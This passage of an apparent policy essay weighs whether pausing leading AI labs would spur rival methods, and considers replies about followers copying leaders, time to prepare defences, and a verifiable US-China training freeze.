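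Slowing the leading labs could also encourage work on replacements for language models. Researchers and investors who could no longer pursue the usual approach would have more reason to try another, and a limit on compute would favor methods that need less of it. If an outsider then found such a method, labs that had promised not to start large training runs could not build on it quickly.

The first reply is that if the leaders stood still, followers would have less to copy and would have to find the way forward themselves, with far less compute. They could plausibly slow down a lot, though nobody has measured how much. This reply is weaker for a group pursuing something other than a language model, because such a group never depended on copying. Even that group might progress more slowly if the leaders stopped producing better research agents.

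A delay would also give everyone time to prepare. Defenders could fix more software, and safety researchers could study designs they now neglect. An outside breakthrough would then do less harm, even if the delay did not postpone it. This benefit depends on people doing such work. A paused lab might use the time to develop new algorithms instead, and apply them all at once when the pause ended.

The third reply is that a slowdown could cover more than the leaders. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has called for a negotiated freeze in which the United States and China would stop training and releasing new models until both could be sure of keeping AI under human control. In their statement, the employees also call for an international effort, and the two governments have at least started talking. Such an agreement would answer Trump's objection if each side could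 check that the other was complying.

Compliance with a slowdown can be checked for runs that need a large data centre. For these runs, a slowdown shorter than the followers' lag carries little risk, and a longer one should cover the followers too. No agreement could reliably cover a group with ten H100s, but such a group doesn't depend on the leaders' pace, so slowing the leaders would do little to help it make a discovery sooner. The main drawback is that the leaders would be slower to respond to a discovery, unless the agreement let them study and test new outside methods during the slowdown.
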